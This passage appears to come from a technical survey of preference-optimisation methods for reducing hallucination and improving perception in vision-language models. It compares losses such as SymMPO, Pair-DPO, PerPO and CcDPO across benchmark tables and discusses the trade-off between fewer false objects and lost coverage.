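### Giving both images a correct answer

To address this, Wu and colleagues give the second image its own answer. They assembled over 11,000 pairs of images that differ in one object, attribute, number or position, creating most of the differences by editing or generating images. To find pairs that are hard to tell apart but not identical, they kept those with similar embeddings in the type of encoder used in vision-language models but different embeddings in DINOv2, a model trained on images alone.

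Their loss, S-VCO, trains the model to make an answer more likely with its matching image than with no image, and less likely with the contradictory image than with no image. The two images then swap roles. Because an edited image matches the answer in one comparison and contradicts it in the other, the model gains nothing by rejecting everything that looks edited.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, criticise mDPO on mathematical grounds. The conditional loss in mDPO subtracts rewards for different images, so the partition function $Z$ does not cancel as it does in DPO. It leaves a remainder of

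$$\beta \log Z(m_w,q) - \beta \log Z(m_l,q)$$

Omitting this remainder breaks the link to the RLHF objective, although the loss can still be a useful training signal. Their own method, SymMPO, restores the link by comparing two answers for each image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y) - \hat r(m,q,y')\big) - \log \sigma\big(\hat r(m',q,y') - \hat r(m',q,y)\big)$$

The second image $m'$ is the one in the dataset most similar to $m$, and $y'$ is the correct answer to the same question about $m'$. A preference based on wording alone raises the loss. If the model ignores both images and prefers $y$ by a margin of 2, the first term drops from 0.693 to 0.127, but the second rises to 2.127, so the total goes up from 1.386 to 2.254.

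SymMPO also includes the ordinary DPO loss, an anchor for both correct answers and a term that keeps the two margins similar. Liu and colleagues compared it with DPO and mDPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the same 21,400 images and questions and the same training settings. The table includes HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and for answers based on language alone.

| Training | Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination | MMHal-Bench rating | AMBER accuracy | HallusionBench accuracy | MMStar |
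|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 2.26 | 71.8 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| DPO | 12.9 | 2.44 | 71.3 | 40.2 | 33.4 |
| mDPO | 19.9 | 2.71 | 80.6 | 42.8 | 34.2 |
| SymMPO | 19.5 | 2.89 | 82.6 | 44.3 | 34.8 |

Plain DPO did better than Liu and colleagues' method on Object HalBench, including with the 13B model. They suspect that the captions they used to label the answers missed small details, but DPO used the same labelled answers, so this does not explain why it did better. The symmetric loss does not explain most of their method's gain on AMBER, since removing it while keeping the other terms only lowered accuracy from 82.6 to 81.7. The MMHal-Bench rating depended on it more, dropping from 2.89 to 2.53.

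They also tried several types of second image. Similar, noisy and newly generated images worked better than black or cropped ones. The good results with noise suggest that a damaged image can be a useful contrast if its content is still recognisable.

### Photographs with an expected object masked out

In HII-DPO, Yang and colleagues keep the ordinary DPO loss and change the photographs. An object detector finds and masks, say, the sink in a kitchen, repeating this until it finds no more sinks. The model to be trained then describes the masked photograph ten times. If at least five descriptions mention a sink, the photograph goes into the dataset, because the model is evidently relying on what kitchens usually contain. Each preference pair consists of two of the model's own continuations of the same text, only one of which mentions an object that the detector cannot find.

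Here, unlike in the penguin example, the model's expectations favour the rejected answer. The loss can still fall without better use of the image if the model learns to mention sinks less often in all kitchens. Yang and colleagues' mathematical explanation includes both stronger visual evidence and weaker expectations as ways to lower the loss. Coverage on AMBER would help to distinguish them, but the published results don't include it.

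For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination fell from 52.7% to 4.0%. On a new test of about 800 masked photographs, the share of descriptions that mentioned the missing object fell from 68.6% to 18.8%. This test uses the same masking as the training data, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to recognise masks. Masking objects at random, without checking which ones the model would invent, still gave much of the benefit, with the two shares falling to 9.3% and 37.2%.

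General ability changed little. LLaVA lost 0.7 points on VQAv2, a large test of questions about photographs, and gained 2.8 on MM-Vet. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of hallucinated descriptions fell from 15.0% to 2.8%, but its MM-Vet score also fell, from 72.0 to 69.8, equivalent to about five fully correct answers.

The researchers also put the masked photographs into mDPO's conditional loss, with the original photograph as the chosen image. They added these comparisons to SENTINEL, an existing preference dataset. Hallucinated descriptions fell from 5.5% with SENTINEL alone to 1.5%, but scores on all four general tests dropped by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Yang and colleagues argue that the scores dropped because most of the chosen answer is still true of the masked photograph. If the sink is masked in a photograph of a kitchen, a description that mentions an oven, a window and a sink is wrong only about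 the sink, yet the loss makes the whole description less likely. They believe this makes the model cautious and erodes its general knowledge. The same problem could contribute to mDPO's poor results on TextVQA, since a crop often leaves part of the answer true.

### Prompts with and without a caption

In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) studied neglect of the caption rather than the image. Their training prompts contained an image, a question and an accurate caption. They measured how much adding the caption widened the margin between the chosen and rejected answers. After DPO, the increase was close to zero for most pairs. Models with larger increases hallucinated less, although this correlation does not prove causation.

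Their method, context-calibrated DPO, rewards that growth directly. If $M(x)$ is the margin for the full prompt and $M(x')$ the margin without the caption, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(M(x)\big) - \lambda_c \log \sigma\big(M(x) - M(x')\big) - \lambda_u \log \sigma\big(M(x')\big)$$

The second term favours a larger margin with the caption. The third prevents the model from achieving this by getting worse without it.

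On Qwen2-VL-2B, 1.6% of Object HalBench descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 2.5% after ordinary DPO on the same captioned prompts. If the test used the customary 300 descriptions, the difference is about three descriptions. The corresponding share on AMBER fell from 17.5% to 16.1%. The model scored 49.1 on MM-Vet, compared with 48.2 after ordinary DPO and 49.9 before training. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, HallusionBench accuracy was 47.0%, half a point lower than with ordinary DPO.

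This method teaches the model to use more of the text in its prompt, so it does not directly address image neglect. Ko and colleagues also tried degrading the image while keeping the caption. Object HalBench results were almost as good, but the share of hallucinated descriptions on AMBER rose to 18.1% with a noisy image and 18.2% with no image, slightly worse than ordinary DPO. They argue that degrading the image removes the main evidence for the answer. The caption may also matter, because the model can still find the correct answer in it.

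### Real slides with opposite findings

In pathology, the evidence in an image can be subtle, and a model can score well by guessing. Zhang and colleagues asked 17 models whether tissue slides showed cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, showing them a blank image, the whole slide or only the marked lesion. Most gave nearly the same answers in all three conditions.

They then built CleanSlide, a set of about 149,000 multiple-choice questions on 9,985 slides, and trained a model called PairSlide with a loss they call Pair-DPO. It uses two real slides that share the question, the type of cancer and the institution that supplied the tissue. Their pathology reports give opposite answers, such as whether dead tissue is present. With slides $m_A$ and $m_B$ and correct answers $y_A$ and $y_B$, the loss is

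$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma\big(\hat r(m_A,q,y_A) - \hat r(m_B,q,y_A)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma\big(\hat r(m_B,q,y_B) - \hat r(m_A,q,y_B)\big)$$

SymMPO and Pair-DPO combine the same four rewards in different orders. Each SymMPO term compares two answers on one image, so $Z$ cancels within the term, but a preference for certain wording cancels only across the two terms. Each Pair-DPO term compares one answer on two images, so the wording preference cancels within the term and $Z$ cancels only if one adds the two margins. Liu and colleagues' criticism of mDPO therefore applies to each half of Pair-DPO too.

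Both slides in a pair come from the same institution, so the model can't tell them apart by each institution's usual staining. Neither slide has been edited, so the model has no damage to detect. Zhang and colleagues compared these pairs with mDPO-style pairs, in which they made the rejected image by removing the relevant parts of a slide. They trained the same starting model for 2,000 steps on each type of pair.

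| Training | Sensitivity | Changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 59.1% |
| Supervised only | 0.084 | 60.5% |
| Supervised and mDPO-style pairs | 0.090 | 60.7% |
| Supervised and real pairs | 0.108 | 65.5% |
| mDPO-style pairs only | 0.067 | 57.7% |
| Real pairs only | 0.190 | 64.8% |

Sensitivity measures how far the answer probabilities differ between two slides with opposite findings, from 0 to 2. The last column covers pairs for which the model's answer changed, and chance would give 50%. Training on mDPO-style pairs alone did not increase sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to recognise the missing parts instead of the disease. This is good evidence for Wu and colleagues' objection, at least for slides, where removing tissue leaves obvious traces.

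Even the best sensitivity to the image is low. On questions that general models could not answer without an image, PairSlide scored 67.4%, but it still scored 57.8% with a blank input. Some of this insensitivity may be justified. A report covers the whole specimen, while a slide shows one section of it, so the reported finding may not be visible.

PairSlide also did well on slides from two outside collections, scoring 59.0% and 57.6% with the image, compared with 49.4% and 42.4% without it. Another model, EAGLE, gained more from the image on the first collection (12.8 points, compared with 9.6 for PairSlide) but was less accurate overall.

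### Gains beyond hallucination tests

Wu and colleagues tested S-VCO on a wide range of abilities. For LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B, it improved scores by about 4% on vision-centred tests, such as CV-Bench and RealWorldQA, and by about 10% on LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet. It did slightly worse on ScienceQA, where removing the images lowers the original model's score by only about 4%. In general, S-VCO helped more on tests that depended more on their images, as we would expect if the model had learned to use images better.

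Two features of the study weaken this evidence. The three tests with the largest gains, LLaVA-Bench, MM-Vet and MMHal-Bench, all use a language model as the grader. The DPO and mDPO models in the main comparison were trained on VLFeedback instead of the new image pairs, so the difference in data may explain some of S-VCO's lead.

Zhang and colleagues controlled for the data when they applied Pair-DPO to ordinary photographs. They trained eight vision-language models on 1,886 pairs from NaturalBench, in which the same question has different answers for two images. They tested the models on other images. A group of two questions and two images counts as correct only if the model gets all four answers right. The table shows the percentage of correct groups, and sensitivity on the same scale as before.

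| Model | Correct groups before training | Supervised only | With Pair-DPO | Sensitivity, supervised → Pair-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.4 | 18.4 | 21.0 | 0.73 → 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.3 | 32.4 | 33.2 | 1.07 → 1.22 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31.1 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 1.14 → 1.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.3 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 1.18 → 1.28 |

Supervised training on the pairs produced most of the improvement. Pair-DPO then made all eight models' answers change more when the image changed, but it raised accuracy on individual questions by only 0.2 to 1.7 points.

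The same experiment included objectives modelled on SymMPO and S-VCO. Pair-DPO gave the highest or joint highest sensitivity on every model and the most correct groups on five of the eight. The weakest objective generally used a similar image from elsewhere as the rejected one, without checking that it changed the correct answer. It produced fewer correct groups than supervised training on seven of the eight models. Even a realistic second image therefore needs to have a different correct answer.

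## Fine-grained perception

A model that relies on the image can still misread a small sign or fail to name a painting. The best-known evidence that DPO helps with such tasks comes from Silkie, which improved more at reading text and recognising artworks than at judging colour and position. Researchers have since built preference pairs specifically to improve perception, using measured errors, enlarged details or several images at once.

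### What improved in Silkie

Li and colleagues made Silkie by training Qwen-VL-Chat, which has about 7 billion parameters, on VLFeedback. Each training step used 256 pairs, and the three passes through the data took less than 30 hours on 16 Nvidia A100 processors. The model's MME perception score rose from 1440.5 to 1539.6, an increase of 6.9%.

The ten perception subtasks improved by about ten points each on average. Text reading and fine-grained tasks such as recognising artworks improved most clearly, while colour and position improved less. Li and colleagues concluded that DPO on VLFeedback mainly improves fine-grained perception and complex cognition.

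The evidence is weaker for text reading than for artworks because the text-reading subtask has only 40 questions, and two more correct answers could raise its score by 15 points. The artwork subtask has several hundred questions, so a few lucky answers affect its score much less.

The training data may explain part of this pattern. About a sixth of VLFeedback's instructions concern images full of text, so the model was trained on many examples that involve reading. A dataset with more questions about position might have produced a different pattern.

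### Better vision, better recall or fewer wrong yeses

Most of MME's fine-grained tasks require knowledge as well as vision. A model may extract every relevant feature of a painting and still be unable to name the painter. Li and colleagues describe the tasks on posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks as tests of "knowledge resources". GPT-4V wrote some of the answers in VLFeedback and rated its own highly, so the chosen answers probably contained many correct names. Training on them could have taught Qwen-VL-Chat new names or made it better at recalling names it had already learned.

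Reading text depends less on such knowledge, so an improvement in reading is better evidence of improved vision. But a model can also guess a partly legible word from its context, and 40 questions are too few to tell whether a gain comes from better vision or better guessing.

A change in how readily the model answers yes could also raise the score. Suppose a subtask has 100 images, and for 40 of them the model answers yes to both questions. One of the two answers is right, so each of these images contributes 50 points to the average. If training makes the model less likely to answer yes, it may correctly change one answer to no for ten of these images. Each of those ten then contributes 200 points, and the subtask score rises by 15. The model may already have given yes a higher probability on the question where yes was correct, in which case it needed only a stricter threshold for answering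 yes.

One could test for this by comparing how likely the model is to answer yes to each of the two questions about an image. A general shift towards yes or no affects both questions, so it would not usually change which has the higher probability of yes. The published Silkie scores do not allow this comparison.

The training data could have affected this habit. VLFeedback contains 12,357 instructions from LRV, a collection that includes questions about whether something is in the image. One question is whether there is an analogue clock with a white frame on the wall. GPT-4V preferred the answer that there wasn't, although all the human annotators agreed that the clock was there. Training on such a pair teaches the model to deny something visible. In an example from MMHal-Bench, however, Silkie correctly answered that there was a vase with a red flower on one of the wooden stools, while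 Qwen-VL-Chat answered that there wasn't.

Silkie improved on MM-Vet, which does not use yes-or-no questions, so a change in how often the model answers yes cannot easily explain that improvement. Some of Silkie's gain is therefore probably real, but much of it could come from better recall of names.

### Supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset

Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4V's answers from VLFeedback raised perception at least as much as DPO did. The fine-tuned model beat Silkie by 43 points on MME perception and by 0.8 points on MM-Vet. These leads are too small to show that supervised fine-tuning is better, but they undermine the claim that Silkie's perception improved because of DPO in particular, since training on good answers to varied questions about images was enough to produce a similar gain.

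Another version of Qwen-VL-Chat, fine-tuned on a collection of image descriptions written by GPT-4V (ShareGPT4V), supports this. It scored 1527.4 on MME perception. This result comes from a different study, whose starting model may have scored higher than Silkie's, so the gain may have been smaller.

DPO had a clearer advantage in reasoning, where Silkie's DPO training raised scores and supervised fine-tuning lowered them. Comparing preferred answers with rejected ones may therefore have mattered more for preserving or improving reasoning than for perception.

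DPO does not improve perception with every set of preference pairs. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat only on the pairs meant to prevent harmful answers, its MME perception score rose by 12 points, well within the margin of error. They also tested released models that other teams had trained to hallucinate less. POVID had lowered LLaVA-1.5's perception score from 1510.7 to 1423.9, and HA-DPO had lowered it slightly, to 1502.6.

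Even VLFeedback did not help every model equally. On the image questions in SEED-Bench, one LLaVA-Next model stayed at 71.7 after DPO and another rose from 68.2 to 69.8.

### Rewards from measured errors

For some visual tasks, a program can measure how wrong an answer is, so no person or model has to judge it. *PerPO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses two such tasks. In the first, the model gives the coordinates of a box around a described object. The score is the area where this box overlaps the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If two boxes of the same size overlap by half their width, the score is a third. In the second task, the model transcribes a page of dense text, and a program counts the edits needed to correct the transcription.

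The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question about an object's location and kept the 3,000 questions whose best and worst answers differed most. They selected 1,800 text-reading examples in the same way.

Ordinary DPO would use only the best and worst answers. PerPO compares every pair of answers and gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in score. If $s_i$ is the measured score of answer $i$ and $\hat r_i$ its implicit reward, the loss is

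$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PerPO}} = -\sum_{s_i > s_j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(\hat r_i - \hat r_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(s_i - s_j)^{\gamma}}{\sum_{s_k > s_l} (s_k - s_l)^{\gamma}}$$

Results were best with $\gamma$ at 0.5. For three boxes with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, this gives the comparison between the best and the worst a weight of 0.41, and the other two comparisons 0.29 each. With $\gamma$ at 0, all three comparisons would count equally.

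The table shows the percentage of correct boxes on RefCOCO, a test of finding described objects in photographs. A box counts as correct if its overlap score is at least 0.5.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | PerPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0 | 59.4 | 60.6 | 63.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 84.9 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 73.6 | 74.7 | 79.5 | 82.2 |

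Supervised fine-tuning produced about two-thirds of PerPO's improvement on LLaVA-1.5 but only about an eighth on LLaVA-OneVision, where even ordinary DPO did much better than fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared models trained on different amounts of page text. PerPO and supervised fine-tuning performed about equally well on models that could read dense pages poorly or not at all, and PerPO became the better method as that ability grew. They concluded that supervised fine-tuning is better suited to teaching a basic skill, and preference training to making full use of it.

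Another experiment suggests why. Using the correct answer to pick the best of 20 boxes sampled from a model raised accuracy on the related RefCOCOg test by about half. So the model could often find the object, but not reliably on the first attempt. Preference training can make those better attempts more likely without teaching the model anything new about images.

Zhu and colleagues attribute PerPO's advantage over ordinary DPO mainly to ranking many answers and using their measured scores as weights, but some other difference between the training runs must explain most of its lead on RefCOCO+, a variant of the test. With two answers per question, there is only one comparison and its weight is 1, so PerPO's loss is identical to DPO's. PerPO still scored 55.4, compared with 50.9 for DPO. With 20 answers, the scores were 57.4 and 52.9, the same 4.5-point gap. On RefCOCOg, the gap widened from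 3.3 to 4.3 points, so ranking more answers may have helped a little there.

PerPO also improved page reading, mostly by reducing omissions. In a LLaVA-NeXT model trained on 25,000 pages of text, the share of page text it reproduced rose from 37% to 44%, and the share of its output that was correct rose from 71% to 73%. Ordinary DPO raised these shares to 41% and 73%.

Training LLaVA-1.5 to locate objects had mixed effects on its other abilities. On MM-Vet, its score rose from 26.7 to 29.3 for questions involving text but fell from 22.9 to 19.5 for those involving knowledge. The share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination rose from 54% to 57%, though supervised fine-tuning and ordinary DPO raised it more. Adding more training data kept improving object location but lowered the LLaVA-Bench score, so training on a narrow perceptual task can eventually make a model less useful in general.

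### Enlarged details and noisy images

A model may also attend to the right part of an image and still give the wrong answer. In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this with preference pairs that the model generates itself. They took images and questions from RLHF-V but not its human labels.

Their method creates two pairs for each image:

- **Detail pairs.** A map of the model's attention identifies the part of the image most relevant to the answer. The model writes the chosen answer after seeing the whole image and an enlarged crop of that part. It writes the rejected answer after seeing the image with the same part mildly erased. During training, it sees only the original image.
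- **Robustness pairs.** The model writes the chosen answer from the clean image and the rejected one from a noisy copy. For the chosen answer, a special decoding method favours words that become less likely when the image is noisy. During training, the model sees the noisy copy and learns to prefer the answer written from the clean image.

An additional loss trains the model to give the chosen answer a higher probability when the detail is enlarged than when it is erased. The method gives this detail pair more weight if the crop matches the question better than the whole image does, as measured by CLIP.

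Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of training on the detail pairs using TextVQA, which marks where the answer appears in each photograph. They selected questions for which the model's average attention inside the marked area was more than 14 times its average attention elsewhere. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 66.3% of these correctly before training on the detail pairs and 70.1% afterwards. After ordinary DPO on RLHF-V's human-labelled pairs, it answered 65.7% correctly. These results are some of the most direct evidence that preference training can improve how a model uses details it already attends to. However, training made attention more concentrated, so the selected questions may have differed between models.

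The robustness pairs are meant to help with poor images. On POPE, the trained model's F1 was more than four points higher than the original model's under moderate noise, but all models got worse as the noise became heavy. If noise hides a detail completely, a loss that favours the answer from the clean image rewards guessing. Questions about illegible details would show whether the model has learned to recognise details in noisy images or to guess when it can't make them out.

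Both types of pairs seem necessary. The full method raised average F1 on POPE from 85.1 to 87.4, but the score reached only 85.3 without the robustness pairs and 85.8 without the detail pairs.

The method also helped newer models, though not equally. On HallusionBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 65.2%, compared with 62.6% after DPO on human-labelled pairs. The 3B version's accuracy rose only from 58.1% to 58.6%, and DPO on human-labelled pairs raised it slightly more, to 59.1%.

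### Several images at once

To answer a question about several images, a model must also keep track of which detail belongs to which image. *Zooming from Context to Cue* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaVA-OneVision-7B was poor at this. When the model was asked to describe a sequence of images one by one, its coverage of the sequence was 74% with four images but only 10% with eight. Giving it captions along with the images raised its accuracy on questions by about seven points, which suggests that failing to describe each image properly was limiting its reasoning.

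Their method, CcDPO, has three stages. In the first, the chosen answer describes every image in order, while the rejected answer leaves out or shortens a description, or swaps the descriptions of two images. In the second, a box or point marks part of each image, and the model learns to prefer descriptions of the marked parts to descriptions of other parts of the same images. The third uses the loss from S-VCO, which compares a matching image with a contradictory one. The researchers generated the 42,000 training examples automatically, largely by combining existing descriptions of single images.

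After training, coverage rose to 100% for four images and 83% for eight. LLaVA-OneVision's average score on seven multi-image tests rose from 62.5 to 67.1, compared with 64.1 after supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset. Qwen2-VL-7B's average rose from 63.9 to 66.6, compared with 64.5 after supervised fine-tuning. The rejected answers therefore seem to account for more than half of the improvement in both models.

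MuirBench, one of the seven tests, has separate scores for different tasks. They show how much the effects differ between models.

| Task | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, before → after | Qwen2-VL-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 24.7 → 39.3 | 39.7 → 39.9 |
| Judging similarity | 33.1 → 49.5 | 46.4 → 46.9 |
| Spotting differences | 30.0 → 39.1 | 34.4 → 37.9 |
| Understanding diagrams | 55.0 → 60.1 | 41.9 → 53.8 |
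| Matching images and text | 46.9 → 56.7 | 54.3 → 61.4 |
| Putting images in order | 20.3 → 13.0 | 9.3 → 18.8 |
| Geography | 46.0 → 41.0 | 25.0 → 20.0 |
| Locating objects | 29.7 → 28.6 | 28.5 → 23.8 |

Both models improved at spotting differences, understanding diagrams and matching images with text, but got worse at geography and locating objects. Counting and judging similarity improved greatly in LLaVA-OneVision but hardly at all in Qwen2-VL. LLaVA-OneVision started with much lower scores on these two tasks, so training may have fixed a weakness that Qwen2-VL did not share.

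Text reading also improved in one model and worsened in another. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in single images, LLaVA-OneVision rose from 47.3 to 51.0, but Qwen2-VL fell from 85.6 to 83.5. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that their dataset contains little text-reading data. Even human-labelled pairs can produce uneven gains. MM-RLHF, which uses them, improved text reading but lowered performance on high-resolution images.

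In *S2H-DPO*, Shukla, Jandial and Ross (2026) argue that models should also learn to find the relevant image themselves. The earlier MIA-DPO method used questions that name the image to look at, such as one about the colour of the car in the second image. S2H-DPO adds questions that compare several named images and questions that require searching all the images. The comparisons involve judging family relationships from faces or doing arithmetic with shapes in computer-generated images. In a typical search question, the model must describe the image that contains a peacock. The chosen answer describes that image, and the rejected answer describes the whole set without singling it out.

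With 20,000 examples of each type, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average on three multi-image tests rose from 43.7 to 49.0. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone reached 46.9, again more than half of the gain. Newer models improved less, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B rising from 65.7 to 68.2 and Qwen3-VL-2B from 60.3 to 62.1. Scores on single-image tests hardly changed.

The search questions may have contributed less than the design suggests. LLaVA-1.5 reached 48.1 after training only on comparisons, almost as high as with all three types. Shukla and colleagues also tested search directly, with 500 questions that asked which of three to five images contained a certain object. The trained model answered 31% correctly, up from 24%. If each number of images was equally common, random guessing would score about 26%, so the original model was no better than chance and the trained model was only slightly better.

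### Medical images

Medical images are a demanding test because important findings may be subtle and look nothing like objects in ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues compared nine forms of DPO with supervised fine-tuning on LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. Some forms changed only the answer, some only the image and some both. They trained each model on 10,000 instructions from its own training data, using the same instructions for supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

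All nine forms raised average accuracy on three sets of questions about radiology and pathology images, but so did supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Nine forms of DPO | Forms that beat supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 38.7 | 41.0 | 39.0 to 42.0 | 3 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 49.1 | 51.9 | 49.6 to 53.2 | 4 |

The only form of DPO that beat supervised fine-tuning on both models was plain DPO with GPT-4o's false answers as the rejected ones. It led by 0.3 points on LLaVA-Med and 1.3 on HuatuoGPT-Vision. The standard error of each average is about 0.9 points if the questions are independent, so these leads could be due to chance. DPO therefore had no dependable advantage on medical questions.

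The results for written descriptions were even less consistent. Seven of the nine forms made LLaVA-Med's radiology reports less complete, although supervised fine-tuning did too. Adding noise to the rejected image cut the share of contradicted statements in LLaVA-Med's image captions from 19.6% to 9.4%, the lowest of any method, but the share of reference statements the captions covered also fell, from 9.1% to 8.2%.

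Experts who reviewed LLaVA-Med's output found that misreading the image was still the main problem. Before DPO, the model misread the image in 90% of captions and 97.5% of radiology reports, and most of these errors were severe. With one DPO model, the share of captions with severe errors fell to 50%, but the share with minor errors rose from 7.5% to about 30%, so about 80% of captions still contained a visual error.

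Kim and colleagues then built pairs around four recurring kinds of misreading. They changed key words in the correct answer, such as a location in the body, and found a real image to match the new wording. The model had to distinguish the two images as well as the two answers. LLaVA-Med's accuracy on the medical questions rose to 45.6%, which was 3.6 points higher than with the best of the nine earlier forms and 4.6 points higher than with supervised fine-tuning. The gain is hard to attribute to chance, but the model still scored lower than HuatuoGPT-Vision had before any additional training.

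## Hallucination, completeness and yes/no recognition

Models trained to hallucinate less made fewer false statements on some tests, but many also left true details out of their descriptions or became worse at simple yes-or-no questions.

### The early models

In 2024, Li and colleagues retested three of these models. POVID raised LLaVA-1.5's rating on MMHal-Bench from 2.42 to 2.69, although it lowered the model's MME perception score. HA-DPO's scores fell slightly on all six tests in the comparison, including MMHal-Bench, where it scored 2.24. LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, also improved on MMHal-Bench, but its MME perception score fell from 1315.7 to 1203.3. The DPO loss therefore cannot be the only cause of such declines.

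POVID looked better in its developers' own tests than in a later retest. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, reported that it more than halved LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR$_s$ score, from 66.8 to 31.8, and raised its POPE score from 85.9 to 86.9. When Yang and colleagues retested the released model for their work on OPA-DPO, the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination fell only from 55.7% to 50.7%, and accuracy on POPE's hardest questions hardly changed. The tests differ, but POVID clearly did not help equally on all of them.

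HA-DPO's most striking success was with MiniGPT-4, an early open model that answered yes to almost every question. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's share of yes answers on one part of POPE fell from 98.7% to 42.2%, while its accuracy rose from 51.1% to 86.1%. Its MME perception score rose from 733.8 to 1092.2. MME also consists of yes-or-no questions, so much of that gain probably came from the model no longer answering yes to almost everything. The share of sentences in its descriptions that contained a hallucination fell only from 47.3% to 44.4%.

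DPO can also improve a model's descriptions while making its yes-or-no answers worse. Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with DPO on VLFeedback and, separately, on the human comparisons behind LLaVA-RLHF. The CHAIR$_s$ score improved to 56.3 and 54.0 respectively, but the POPE score dropped from 85.9 to 83.7 and 81.5. Gains on one measure therefore do not guarantee gains on the other.

### Fewer false objects, but fewer true ones

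OPA-DPO reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B much more than POVID or HA-DPO did. On AMBER, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 7.7% to 2.2%, but coverage, the share of the image's annotated objects that the model mentioned, also fell, from 51.6% to 47.9%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model had become slightly conservative and might omit ambiguous details.

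The supervised fine-tuning that precedes DPO in their method cut hallucinated objects to 5.6% and raised coverage to 52.8%. DPO then removed more than half of the remaining hallucinations but lowered coverage by about five points.

Omission can be much more extreme. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) reports that one way of generating preference pairs for descriptions made a model's captions more than 70% shorter. The paper's example caption contained no hallucinations but left out much of the scene.

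Caption length does not always reveal the problem. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) tested four released versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 photographs. CHAIR-DPO uses CHAIR scores to choose its preference pairs, and CSR has the model rank its own answers with help from CLIP.

| Model | Object mentions that are false | Labelled objects named | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 |
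| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 |

RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's but named fewer kinds of object, an average of 2.2 compared with 3.2. None of the four models improved significantly on a measure that combines the accuracy and completeness of the named objects.

Lee then measured how much of the improvement the original model could achieve by ending its captions earlier. False objects tend to appear late in a caption, so a shorter caption usually has a lower hallucination rate. Lee raised the score that the original model gave to ending its caption until the model named the same share of labelled objects as each trained model. On two sets of 500 photographs, this change reproduced between 58% and 86% of the reduction in false mentions for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR.

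The remaining improvement seems real, at least for RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO. When the original model named as many labelled objects as RLAIF-V, its rate of false mentions was still about four points higher. On AMBER, where RLAIF-V lost only 1.8 points of coverage, early stopping explained a fifth of RLAIF-V's gain but all of CSR's.

Lee lowered the score for ending the caption so that the trained models would write more, but this recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost objects, because about 95% of the added object mentions repeated something already in the caption. The original model's caption of the same photograph named about half of the objects that the trained models missed. Adding the objects that the original model was most confident about restored nearly all the lost coverage, and the captions still contained fewer hallucinations than the original model's. However, fewer than half of the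 added objects were correct.

### Plain DPO and its variants on Qwen2.5-VL

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and its released variants differ in their training data. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) compared several methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For plain DPO, mDPO, SymMPO and OPA-DPO, the preference data came from the model's own answers, labelled by a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

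They rated descriptions with a caption score that combines accuracy and completeness. If $h$ is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated and $c$ is coverage, the score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{caption score} = \frac{2\,(1-h)\,c}{(1-h)+c}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so a model cannot make up for poor coverage with perfect accuracy. In the earlier example of an image with 12 labelled objects, the longer description names eight correct objects and two false ones, and has a caption score of 73. The shorter one contains no hallucinations but names only four objects, so it scores 50.

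The table shows this score on AMBER next to two measures of yes-or-no answers: accuracy on AMBER's questions and the PhD index. The PhD benchmark includes questions with misleading text and images that defy common sense. GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO are online reinforcement learning methods.

| Training | AMBER caption score | AMBER yes/no accuracy | PhD index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 83.9 | 66.6 |
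| DPO | 77.7 | 71.8 | 61.0 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| SymMPO | 75.5 | 85.4 | 68.0 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 85.4 | 67.3 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 83.8 | 66.6 |
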